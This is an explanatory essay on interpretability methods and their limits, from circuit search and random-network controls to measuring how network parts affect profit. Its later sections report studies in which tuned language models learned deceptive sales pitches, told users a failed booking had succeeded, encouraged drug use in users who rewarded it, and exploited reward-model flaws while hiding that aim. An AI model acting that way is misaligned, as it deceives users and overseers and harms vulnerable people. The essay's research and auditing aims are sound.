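A set of neurons is necessary if it overlaps with every sufficient circuit, so removing the set always breaks the behaviour. In the XOR network, *h*₁ and *h*₃ form such a set, because each faithful circuit contains at least one of them. Such sets would be useful in networks with backups, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small one is also NP-hard. Counting the sufficient circuits is at least as hard, so there is no known fast way to determine in general how many rivals a circuit has.

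Settling for a nearly smallest circuit doesn't help in the worst case. The researchers considered algorithms that return

- a circuit at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest,
- a circuit as close to the smallest as desired, in proportion, given more time,
- the right answer for all but a few networks,
- the right answer with high probability for every network, or
- the right answer every time, with a high probability of being fast.

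Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee any of these for the smallest sufficient circuit.

A less ambitious goal, and an easy one, is to find a quasi-minimal circuit. This is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be essential to it, though others may be superfluous. In a network of 100 neurons, a researcher can put the neurons in any order and remove them from the front. The behaviour is present with all the neurons and absent with none, so at some step removing one more neuron breaks it. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a step in about seven tests.

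Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular search tools such as ACDC, which go through the parts one at a time, are well suited to this easier problem. This would explain why the circuits these tools find are often useful but contain unnecessary parts and change with the settings.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

These proofs show that any fast algorithm would fail on some networks, but they don't show that those include the networks people train. Satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, is hard in the same sense, yet existing programs solve many large cases. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the single-input version of the circuit problem can be converted into satisfiability, so researchers could try those programs on it. Trained networks might also have structure that makes their circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and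 colleagues think the evidence so far is against this.

The proofs also require the circuit to reproduce the network's output exactly, whereas researchers usually accept a circuit that preserves, say, 90% of a logit difference. Adolfi and colleagues did not settle whether allowing errors in the output makes the search easier. The proofs don't apply to measuring a single chosen part, which takes only one or two runs of the network.

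The hardness results matter more for checking that a circuit is the smallest than for finding it. An approximate method might well return the smallest circuit, and a researcher could quickly confirm that it works on the chosen inputs. But confirming that no smaller circuit works is as hard as searching for the smallest one.

### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

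The same thing can happen with the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. If a researcher tests each head at the 5% significance level, about seven will pass even if none is relevant. A stricter threshold fixes this problem. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* focuses more on results that are far better than chance and still don't depend on anything the network learned.

Its main example uses BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers trained a linear probe on each layer's activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 1,000 sentences. Every layer did much better than guessing. They then repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights and calculated

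*p* = (1 + number of random networks that did at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If three of the 100 random networks match the trained one, for instance, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. On this test, no layer of the trained BERT was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in bad reviews. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its advantage over the random networks did grow in later layers, but the probe's accuracy was not good evidence that it had.

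Some findings hold up under this kind of control. In Pythia-160M, a probe could partly predict the location of a place from its name. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training added something, although much of the information was already in the embeddings.

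SAEs raise the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described each feature, and the researchers tested whether it could use the description to recognise the tokens that activated the feature.

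In many settings, the descriptions were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones, though the gap was larger in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers gave every occurrence of a token in the trained models a new random embedding. The scores then fell almost to chance, so the test was at least detecting some regularity in the text.

Most features in the random networks responded to one token or a few, however deep the layer, while features in the trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues point out that the SAEs may have described the random networks correctly, since those networks do preserve information about their input. But a good description score is not evidence of a learned computation.

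Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. In Gemma-2-2B, they compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which either the feature directions or the weights that determine when a feature is active were frozen at random values. In another version, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

| Test | Trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
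|---|---|---|
| Variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The version with movable directions is a weak control, because a direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and also a cosine of 0.6 with something it has learned. Even so, the small gaps mean that a high score on these tests doesn't prove that an SAE has found the network's own features.

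The outcome also depends on the kind of SAE. In the researchers' synthetic data, most kinds recovered under a tenth of the true features, but one called TopK recovered 43%. TopK recovered 99.9% when all the features were equally common.

### An effect through an unused pathway

Causal experiments avoid some of these errors because they change the network instead of looking for correlations. But they can also mislead when researchers patch a single direction that spans several neurons. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input *x* using three neurons:

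*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*)

*y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The output doesn't depend on *h*₁, and *h*₂ is zero for every input, so the network normally copies its input through *h*₃ alone. Suppose a researcher runs it on *x* = 1 and patches in activations from *x* = 5. Patching *h*₁ or *h*₂ by itself doesn't change the output. But patching along the direction halfway between them changes *h* from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch used the variation in *h*₁, which has no effect on the output, to turn on *h*₂, which the network never uses. The result could mislead the researcher into thinking that the network stores its input along that direction.

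Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. They ran an automated search for a direction that would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers patched | Logit difference removed |
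|---|---|
| All of MLP 8 | −8% |
| One direction in MLP 8 | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% |
| One direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, although patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the single direction's effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of it that the MLP's output weights ignore. They concluded that the patch had created a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They accepted the direction in the residual stream as a real representation of the names' order because it passed their checks and fitted what Wang and colleagues had found about the circuit.

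Wu and colleagues, some of whom had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a real representation often includes variation that later weights ignore, so a representation can fail this check and still be real. In the three-neuron network, they show that even the direction of *h*₃ fails the check. Patching the whole direction gives an output of 5, but patching only the part that can affect the output gives 1.8.

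That number depends on how they scaled the patch. If the remaining part is stretched back to full length, as in an ordinary patch, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, so Wu and colleagues are right that the check can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, compared with about 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Several parts of GPT-2 contribute to the same signal, so one part that shifts the logit difference by almost half is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

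The remaining disagreement is about what the MLP does in a normal run. It could contain two signals about the names' order that cancel out, in which case the patch revealed something real by changing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but implausible, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating parts would need such a pair. Either way, the size of the patch's effect doesn't show how much the direction contributes in a normal run.

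### Locating a fact and editing it

The same gap affects attempts to change what a model knows. Researchers had used activation patching to find the layers where a model recalls a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and then edited the weights there. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that locating a fact this way did not predict where an edit would work. Makelov and colleagues describe the edits as succeeding whether or not the edited weights contained the fact.

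These edits add a matrix *uv*ᵀ to a layer's weights, so the layer adds *u* to its output whenever its input points along *v*. If *v* matches the Eiffel Tower and *u* promotes "Rome", the model may say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome even if the layer had no role in producing "Paris". Patching the original model tests which parts the normal answer depends on, whereas an edit only needs a part that can influence the answer. Many layers can, because they all write to the same residual stream.

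Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to an edit of this kind, so an edit can also work through a normally unused pathway. They cite studies in which changing one fact often failed to change related facts as it should, as one would expect if the edit overrode an answer without changing the knowledge behind it.

### Important parts that aren't relevant

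A part can also have a large, real effect for reasons unrelated to the question. In *What Would Falsify It?* (September 2026), Eftekharizadeh studied multiple-choice questions that began with a hint, a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The hint made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but they rarely mentioned the expert when explaining their answers. Eftekharizadeh investigated whether the computation behind the explanation still used the hint.

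An earlier test with a different hint, using only 35 questions, seemed to find a small circuit for the hint's effect on the answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, 24 of 476 parts recovered 91% of that effect, 2.85 times as much as random parts matched for layer and type. When Eftekharizadeh scored the effect over the full sequence of tokens, the ratio fell to 1.28, and one randomly chosen part reproduced 104% of the effect. The method had picked out parts that matter for producing text in general.

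Patching was similarly misleading. Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This shifted the measured output by 0.194 when the hint named the original option and by 0.189 when it named another, so almost none of the shift depended on which option the hint named.

The choice of control mattered most in an experiment on directions. In one model, a direction that predicted the hinted option very accurately also affected the explanation, clearly more than a random direction with similar geometry. The finding would have looked secure if random directions had been the only control. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels and fitted a new direction in the same way, that direction produced 61% to 76% of the same effect.

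A fourth model passed all the controls on one measure, although the real and scrambled directions changed its activations by different amounts. Eftekharizadeh does not conclude that the explanations are independent of the hint, because they could depend on it in a way these experiments didn't test.

### Tests for an attribution

No set of tests can guarantee that an attribution is the only correct one, and researchers who are still exploring don't need to run them all. But a claim such as "these three heads supply the name" is much more credible if it passes the following tests, most of which require no retraining.

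- Run the same method on untrained networks. With 20 random versions, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or just under 0.05, and with 100 it is just under 0.01. Randomising everything tests whether the result needs any training at all. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the later layers tests whether those layers add anything.
- Compare the chosen parts with random ones from the same layers, of the same type and with similar general importance. If the claim concerns a direction, fit another to scrambled labels and check that both interventions change the activations by similar amounts.
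- Choose the parts on one set of inputs and test them once on another, with the measure and the passing score fixed in advance. The new inputs should include different wording and situations, because a circuit can work well on one template and fail on the next.
- Repeat the search with resampled prompts, different random seeds and other reasonable settings. Report how often each part is selected and how much its score varies, and list any other circuits that do equally well.
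- Predict the results of interventions before running them. The predictions should cover forcing parts on as well as removing them, changing several parts together, and changing parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant. In the XOR network, a researcher who believed that only *h*₁ and *h*₂ mattered would predict that forcing *h*₃ on has no effect, and a single run would prove them wrong.

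## What changes when the measured output is profit?

In the experiments described so far, researchers measured something the network itself produces, such as a logit or a predicted word. Profit also depends on what customers do. An online shop's ranking network scores products, and the scores determine the list a visitor sees. The visitor may buy something, and weeks later the shop learns whether they kept it. To show that an attention head increases profit, the shop has to find out how the head changes the list and how that change affects what customers buy and keep.

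### From a part to a sale

Write *y*(*v*) for the list that visitor *v* normally sees, *y′*(*v*) for the list with one part overridden, and *r*(*v*, *y*) for the profit from showing *v* the list *y*. Then

effect on profit = average over visitors of *r*(*v*, *y′*(*v*)) − *r*(*v*, *y*(*v*))

The shop can compute both lists exactly by running the network twice. But it can show each visitor only one list, so it observes only one of the two profits.

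A part's effect on the list may not predict its effect on profit. Suppose one part determines the order of two nearly identical phone chargers with the same price and margin. Overriding it changes the list for 40% of visitors but leaves profit unchanged. Overriding another part changes the list for only 1% of visitors, but it moves the laptops they want off the first page. If the shop loses $3 on each of those visitors, the average loss is 3 cents across all visitors. Ranking the parts by how often they change the list would put the charger part far ahead.

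The shop could try to work out the missing profits from its sales records. But if the network has always put express delivery first for visitors who seem to be in a hurry, the records don't show what those visitors would do if another option came first. The shop could collect that evidence by showing a small share of visitors a partly random order, but it would lose some sales.

Another option is to train a second model to predict how customers would respond. A part's effect on *predicted* profit is then quick to compute, but it includes any errors in the predictions. Those errors are probably largest for lists unlike any the shop has used before, and overriding a part can produce such lists.

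### What training on profit computes

A shop can also train its network directly on profit, but this training computes something more limited than which weights earn the money.

Suppose the network chooses lists with some randomness. Let *π*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that it shows the list *y* to a visitor with history *x*, *R* the profit from that visit, and *J* the average profit per visit. For any weight *w*, the policy gradient is

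∂*J*/∂*w* = average of *R* · ∂ log *π*(*y* | *x*)/∂*w*

The second factor measures how much a slight increase in *w* would have raised the log-probability of the list the visitor saw. After a profitable visit, training moves every weight in the direction that makes the same list more likely. Engineers usually subtract the average profit from *R* first, which reduces the noise without changing the average result.

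The formula follows from writing *J* as a sum over lists, with each list's probability multiplied by its expected profit. Changing *w* changes only the probabilities, and the slope of *π* equals *π* times the slope of log *π*, so the slope of *J* is an average that the shop can estimate from its visits. The shop doesn't need to know why a list was profitable, so it can train the network without understanding its customers.

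An invented network with two weights illustrates why the slopes aren't shares of the profit. The network shows either product A, which earns $3 on average, or product B, which earns $1. The probability that it shows A is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*w*₁ + *w*₂)). If *w*₁ is 3 and *w*₂ is 0, this probability is about 95% and the average profit is $2.91.

| Weight | Value | Slope of profit | Profit lost if set to zero |
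|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₁ | 3 | $0.09 | $0.91 |
| *w*₂ | 0 | $0.09 | $0 |

The slopes are equal because a slight increase in either weight would have the same effect, although only *w*₁ contributes to the current profit. If training continues until the network almost always shows A, both slopes approach zero, while the profit lost by removing the weights' combined effect approaches $1. The slopes therefore become less useful for finding where the profit comes from as training improves the network.

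In principle, the shop could keep a record of training and add up each weight's slope times its change at every step. For small enough steps, this would divide the whole improvement among the weights. But the totals would describe how profit rose during training, and a weight that helped early may no longer matter. A shop that only compares finished versions and keeps the most profitable one doesn't have the slopes.

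### How many customers it takes to test one part

The direct way to measure a part's effect on profit is a randomised experiment. The shop assigns visitors at random to the normal network or to one with the part altered, and compares the average revenue of the two groups. A common rule for the number of users needed is

users per group ≈ 16 × variance / effect²

With that many users, the experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the given size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. The 16 comes from the variance of the difference between two averages, which is 2 × variance / *n*. The effect has to be about 2.8 times the square root of this quantity, and 2 × 2.8² is roughly 16.

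Revenue varies widely between users because most buy nothing and a few spend a lot. Suppose the mean is $2 per user and the standard deviation is $10. A part that changes revenue by 0.1% changes it by $0.002 per user, so the rule gives 16 × 100 / 0.002², or 400 million users in each group.

| Change in revenue per user | Users per group |
|---|---|
| 10% | 40,000 |
| 1% | 4 million |
| 0.1% | 400 million |

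Testing one part requires this many users. Testing 144 heads separately, the number in GPT-2 small, would require 58 billion, even if all the tests shared one control group. Correcting for the number of tests would multiply that by about two and a half.

The shop can manage with far fewer visitors by running both versions of the network for each one, which identifies in advance whose lists would differ, and comparing revenue only among those visitors. If altering a part changes the list for only 2% of visitors, the other 98% see the same list either way and add only noise. If all of a 0.1% average change in revenue comes from the affected 2%, their own revenue changes by 5%. Detecting that takes 160,000 affected visitors per group, assuming they spend like everyone else. The shop would need about 8 million visitors per group to find them, fifty times fewer than before. This method helps little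 when a part slightly changes almost every list.

A larger shop doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the experiment must also run long enough to count returns and customers who don't come back. Visitors can also affect each other. If those served by the altered network buy all the stock of a popular product, the other group can't buy it.

### Altering many parts at once

The shop can test all the heads in one experiment by deciding at random, separately for each visitor and each head, whether to alter that head. Each head is then altered for half the visitors, so the same 800 million visitors can be used to estimate all 144 effects. COAR's random removals use the same idea, with forward passes in place of customers.

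But a network with half its heads altered would probably produce useless lists. Altering 5% of the heads at a time is safer, but far fewer visitors then see any given head altered, so the experiment needs about 4.2 billion visitors in total. The shop could also alter half the heads more gently. If that halves each effect, detecting it takes four times as many visitors.

The estimates also hide interactions, as Shapley values do. If a product earns $1 per visitor when two heads keep it at the top of the list, each head gets an average effect of 50 cents, whether either head alone is enough or both are needed. The shop could delete one head without losing profit only in the first case.

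Detecting an interaction of a given size takes four times as many users as detecting a single effect of that size, because the experiment has to compare four smaller groups: neither head removed, only the first, only the second, and both. Detecting a 0.1% interaction takes 3.2 billion users. If each head is removed 5% of the time, both are missing in one visit in 400, which makes interactions far harder to detect.

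Some interactions occur entirely outside the network. If one head raises the score of a steel kettle and another raises the score of a glass kettle, the heads' effects on the scores may add up exactly, but their effects on revenue won't, because a customer who wants one kettle won't buy two.

### A written formula for the final score

The system's design determines how much of the path to profit a researcher can calculate. Some systems predict several outcomes separately, such as clicks and purchases, and combine the predictions in a formula that people have written. Others use a network trained end to end to produce a single score that maximises the business measure.

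The social network X uses the first design for its "For You" feed, at least for the main score. X (2026) describes a transformer that takes a user's history and a post and predicts the probability of each action, such as liking, replying or reporting. The score is then

score = sum over actions of weight × predicted probability

X published its production weights in August, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on a Russian security news site. This table applies some of those weights to a post, using invented probabilities.

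| Predicted action | Probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 5% | 0.5 | 0.0250 |
| Reply | 1% | 5 | 0.0500 |
| Copy the link | 0.2% | 20 | 0.0400 |
| "Not interested" | 0.1% | −43.2 | −0.0432 |
| Report | 0.004% | −234 | −0.0094 |
| **Score** | | | **0.0624** |

Suppose overriding one head lowers the predicted probability of a reply to 0.6% and changes nothing else. The score falls by 0.02, about a third, and the formula shows that the whole drop comes from predicted replies. If the network produced only the final score, a researcher would see the same drop but not which prediction it came from.

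Antipov explains that the weights multiply the predicted probabilities of a particular viewer's actions. After the release, some users applied them to counts of past actions instead and calculated that one report cancels out 468 likes (234 ÷ 0.5). X's developers added a note that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to make any difference.

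The sum is adjusted before the final ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, counts about sixty predictions and five later adjustments. For example, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score. The reply weight also rises from 5 to 20 for original posts by people who follow each other. Overriding the invented head above would then lower the score by 0.08 instead of 0.02, although the head's effect inside the transformer is the same. Because these rules are written in code, anyone running the system could include them in the calculation.

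The weights keep changing. Mick, a user who follows the releases, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for "not interested" had reached −55.72 by early December 2026. The like weight was then 0.708, so the penalty had fallen from 86 to 79 times the weight of a like. A head's score measured in August would be out of date, even if the transformer hadn't changed. A researcher who had measured the head's effect on each probability separately could recompute the score with the new weights.

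The 2026 releases are more complete than the one from 2023, when the company was still called Twitter. The 2023 formula had the same form, and Social Media Today lists its weights as 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that a reply had 27 times the weight of a retweet, perhaps because it used a different version of the documentation. It also notes that the 2023 release lacked the trained model's weights and the data. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* points out that different algorithms trained on the same data usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on different data, so the data may matter more than the code.

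The newer system is harder to read in one respect, though. X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", so the transformer now does work that people could previously inspect in the code. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* doubted for a similar reason that the code would settle disputes about whose posts the platform favours. In May, X released a small trained version with two layers and four attention heads, on which outsiders can at least practise attribution.

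A written formula also shows only how a part affects the score. X's formula rewards engagement, but how engagement turns into advertising revenue depends on users and advertisers. The value of 20 for a copied link reflects a judgement about what the company wants, and the formula provides no evidence for that judgement.

### Does separating prediction from the goal make a system worse?

A company might accept a less transparent system if training it directly on the company's goal produced better results. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested a related assumption with image classifiers. In its main example, a network checked chest X-rays for pneumonia, and missing a case counted as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

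They trained one version with those costs built into the training score and another without them, then adjusted the second version's predicted probabilities to reflect the costs. They judged both by the score that included the costs, which the first version had been trained to minimise. Over five runs, the second version did better, with an average loss of 0.749 against 0.805 for the first. The second approach also had a lower average loss for every other type of image they tested.

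Their explanation is that the costs weaken the incentive to learn. If *q* is the probability of pneumonia given the X-ray, the best prediction under the weighted score is

99*q* / (99*q* + 1 − *q*)

With the costs included, the prediction is 96% when *q* is 20% and 99% when *q* is 60%. Without them, the predictions are 20% and 60%. With the costs, telling these two patients apart barely changes the prediction, so training does little to make the network learn the difference.

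The benefit for final decisions was smaller. On a scale that weights correct diagnoses by importance, the pneumonia score rose from 0.292 to 0.309, but the average for two other conditions didn't change. Training without the costs and not adjusting the predictions afterwards was clearly worse than building the costs into training.

This is encouraging for written formulas because it shows that separating predictions from goals need not reduce performance. But Autor and colleagues studied classification with known costs. In a shop, nobody knows exactly how to weight clicks, purchases and returns to predict next year's profit, and a network trained end to end might learn something the written formula leaves out.

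### Models tuned to sell and to please

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied how training on commercial measures changes language models' behaviour. They tuned two open models with eight billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model played 20 different customers, voters or readers, who chose between two texts.

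In one method, the model learned to imitate the pitches that most of the audience preferred. This method credits the whole pitch, so if a winning pitch contains a false claim, the model learns to imitate that claim too. The second method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, which might help it learn which passages worked. Training used 1,024 products, and testing used another 1,024. A third model then checked the pitches for false or harmful statements.

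| Model and task | Training | Win rate against the untuned model | Misleading texts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | preferred texts | 56.3% | 2.28%, 2.41% |
| Llama, sales | with comments | 55.9% | 2.28%, 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | preferred texts | 50.1% | 0.91%, 1.43% |
| Qwen, sales | with comments | 50.5% | 0.91%, 1.27% |
| Llama, social media | preferred texts | 52.8% | 7.78%, 6.64% |
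| Llama, social media | with comments | 52.4% | 7.78%, 5.53% |
| Qwen, social media | preferred texts | 55.4% | 1.66%, 3.97% |
| Qwen, social media | with comments | 57.5% | 1.66%, 4.79% |

According to the paper's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. "Sales" here means wins above 50% in these comparisons, not revenue. The two figures come from different training methods, and the one that gained 6.3 points increased misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% is the relative increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches if the checker read one for each of the 1,024 test products. A difference that small could easily be chance.

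The increase in Qwen's false social media posts is much larger and harder to dismiss. The share of Qwen's election messages with populist language also rose, from 27% to 30%. But success and deception did not always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in wins, while Llama's posts became more popular and *less* misleading.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions from Llama, before and after the second kind of training. In 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, people said that the tuned model's description made them more likely to buy. So the gain extended beyond simulated customers, but the test doesn't show what persuaded people. One tuned pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product information didn't mention. To find out whether such claims increase sales, the researchers could remove them from the tuned pitches and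 repeat the comparison.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied approval instead of sales. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in four settings where they expected trouble. In one, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about an error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

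In a therapy-like setting, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour such as drug use in users who rewarded the encouragement, even when they made up only 2% of users. It still gave the others appropriate advice. Averaging over all users shrinks an effect confined to 2% of them to a fiftieth of its size, so a part responsible for the harmful behaviour could have a negligible average score. The trained models also often did no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

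Attempts to prevent these behaviours had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. When another model filtered out harmful conversations in the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their settings was unrealistic. The experiments show that a model can learn these strategies from ratings alone, but not how often commercial training has such results, because the simulated users were designed to reward harmful answers.

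### Equal profit for different reasons

The booking model could earn the same thumbs-up by booking a ticket or by lying about it, because the user gave the rating before they could find out. Profit can also be the same whether a network is honest or misleading. Suppose one version of a shop's network recommends suitable products. Out of 100 visitors, 5 buy and keep something, and the shop makes $20 on each sale, or $100 in total. Another version makes products look better than they are. This time 8 visitors buy, but 2 return the product. The 6 remaining sales bring in $120 and the returns cost the shop $10 each, so it again makes $100.

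Profit over that period can't distinguish the two versions, and neither can training on it, because *R* averages $1 per visitor for both. Their profits may differ later if misled customers stop coming back. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that networks that perform equally well in training can compute their answers in different ways and then behave differently in new situations. It is a position paper and has no business data, but profit seems especially unlikely to reveal how a network computes its answers because it reduces a whole visit to one number.

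The ambiguity also applies to single parts. A head that responds to signs that a visitor is in a hurry might promote products that arrive tomorrow, or overpriced products that the visitor won't take the time to compare with others. If each behavior adds a cent of profit per visitor, the head gets the same score either way. To tell them apart, the shop would also have to measure something such as returns, complaints or how much customers overpaid.

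None of the studies above traces a business measure to the internal parts of a deployed system. El and Zou, like Williams and colleagues, tuned open models on simulated people and judged the text that the models wrote. X's formula connects predictions to a ranking, but it doesn't connect the transformer's heads to those predictions or the ranking to revenue. A study that made both connections would need access to the network's weights and permission to change what real customers see, and it might need hundreds of millions of customers to detect small effects. Few organisations apart from the system's owner could run it, and the owner might prefer to keep the results private.

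## What can interpretability offer the people who run or audit a profit-tuned system?

Owners and auditors often ask narrower questions than which heads of a network bring in the revenue. A film service may want to recommend fewer best-sellers. An auditor may want to know whether a sales assistant has learned an aim that its developers never intended, and a customer may want to know why a lender turned them down. Interpretability can help with some of these tasks, but how much it adds depends on how well simpler methods, such as changing the input or searching the training data, would work.

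### Adjusting a known concept

A sequential recommender predicts the next item in a person's history, much as a language model predicts the next token. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to do this on public records of film ratings (MovieLens-20M) and music listening (Music4All). They then trained SAEs on the first block's output, which has 64 numbers per item, to see whether any features matched genres. Neither the recommenders nor the SAEs received genre labels.

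For each film genre, the researchers looked for the feature that correlated most closely with it. These features had an average correlation of 0.44 with their genres, compared with 0.20 for the best single coordinates of the original layer. The correlation was highest for horror, at 0.71, and lowest for crime, at 0.29. Other features matched narrower categories, such as Japanese animation, the *Star Wars* series and films from the 1980s. But in the music data, one of the original coordinates tracked pop better than any feature did, perhaps because such a broad genre had been divided among several features.

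Next, the researchers replaced the layer's real output with the SAE's reconstruction. The table shows the results for one film recommender at different sparsity penalties. The last column shows how often the ten recommendations included the user's next film.

| Sparsity penalty | Active features | Variation reconstructed | Next film in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SAE | | | 17.4% |
| 0.1 | 102 | 96% | 17.2% |
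| 0.2 | 29 | 85% | 16.8% |
| 0.3 | 9 | 68% | 15.6% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 34% | 11.2% |

The chosen penalty of 0.1 barely reduced accuracy and gave the best match with genres. At that setting, though, the average item activates 102 features, so the sparse description is longer than the 64 numbers it describes. A person could use it to find one feature, but it would be a poor way to read the network's whole state.

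To steer the recommendations, Klenitskiy and colleagues set one feature to a chosen value and let the rest of the network run. One user's list consisted mostly of action films and thrillers. Setting the science fiction feature to 2 added several science fiction films, and setting it to 5 filled the list with them, though many were also action films or thrillers. For another user, setting it to −2 removed all science fiction. As in the Dallas experiment, such a negative value never occurs in a normal run.

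With values between −2 and 2, ranking accuracy and the range of films recommended usually fell by less than 10%. With values above 5 or below −5, the losses could be much larger. Klenitskiy and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Ahmadov and Mansoury used an SAE to find popularity signals in a recommender and adjusted them to reduce its bias towards popular items.

A linear probe trained on genre labels steered the recommendations about as well as the SAE for science fiction, action and fantasy, better for children's films, and worse for westerns, which are rare. A simpler method is to add a fixed bonus to the score of every science fiction film, which requires no access to the network's activations. Both methods need labels, while an SAE can find features without them. A shop might therefore use an SAE to find a feature for visitors in a hurry, but it would need other evidence, such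 as their delivery choices, to confirm what the feature represents.

All of these results come from stored records, and none of them measure revenue. The accuracy score counts a recommendation as correct only if it matches the user's next recorded choice, so a film the user would have enjoyed but never came across counts as a mistake. The loss of accuracy could therefore overstate or understate the effect on sales. A shop could measure that effect with a randomised experiment, which is far more practical for one adjusted feature than for every head in a network.

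### Looking for an unknown aim

An auditor who suspects a hidden aim may not know what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find one anyway. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model and describes its training. The model first learned from documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. It then learned to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes and avoided advising people to see a doctor.

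Marks and colleagues gave the model to four teams who knew nothing about its aim. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. Their methods included SAEs, searching the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal itself. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. This is good evidence that access matters, but it doesn't show which kind of access matters most, because there were only four teams and the successful ones had both the weights and the data.

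Later experiments suggest that much of the SAE's usefulness came from the data it was trained on. Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with an autonomous AI agent. The agent could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but it failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the SAE may have been working as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. If so, an auditor who had the documents could search them directly.

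In the game, as in the commercial tuning in the previous section, the model learns to please an evaluator. But this model's training data described its aim in plain English, which gives both a search and an SAE something to find. A sales assistant that learned to mislead customers purely from sales figures would have no such description in its training data.

### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wanted a tool that could help without the incriminating data. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles an SAE but uses ordinary text in place of a list of features. One module, the verbalizer, takes an activation *h* and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens. A second module, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation:

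error = ‖*h* − reconstruction from *z*‖²

The researchers report the share of variation recovered. They calculate it by dividing the average error by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean, then subtracting the result from 1. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect.

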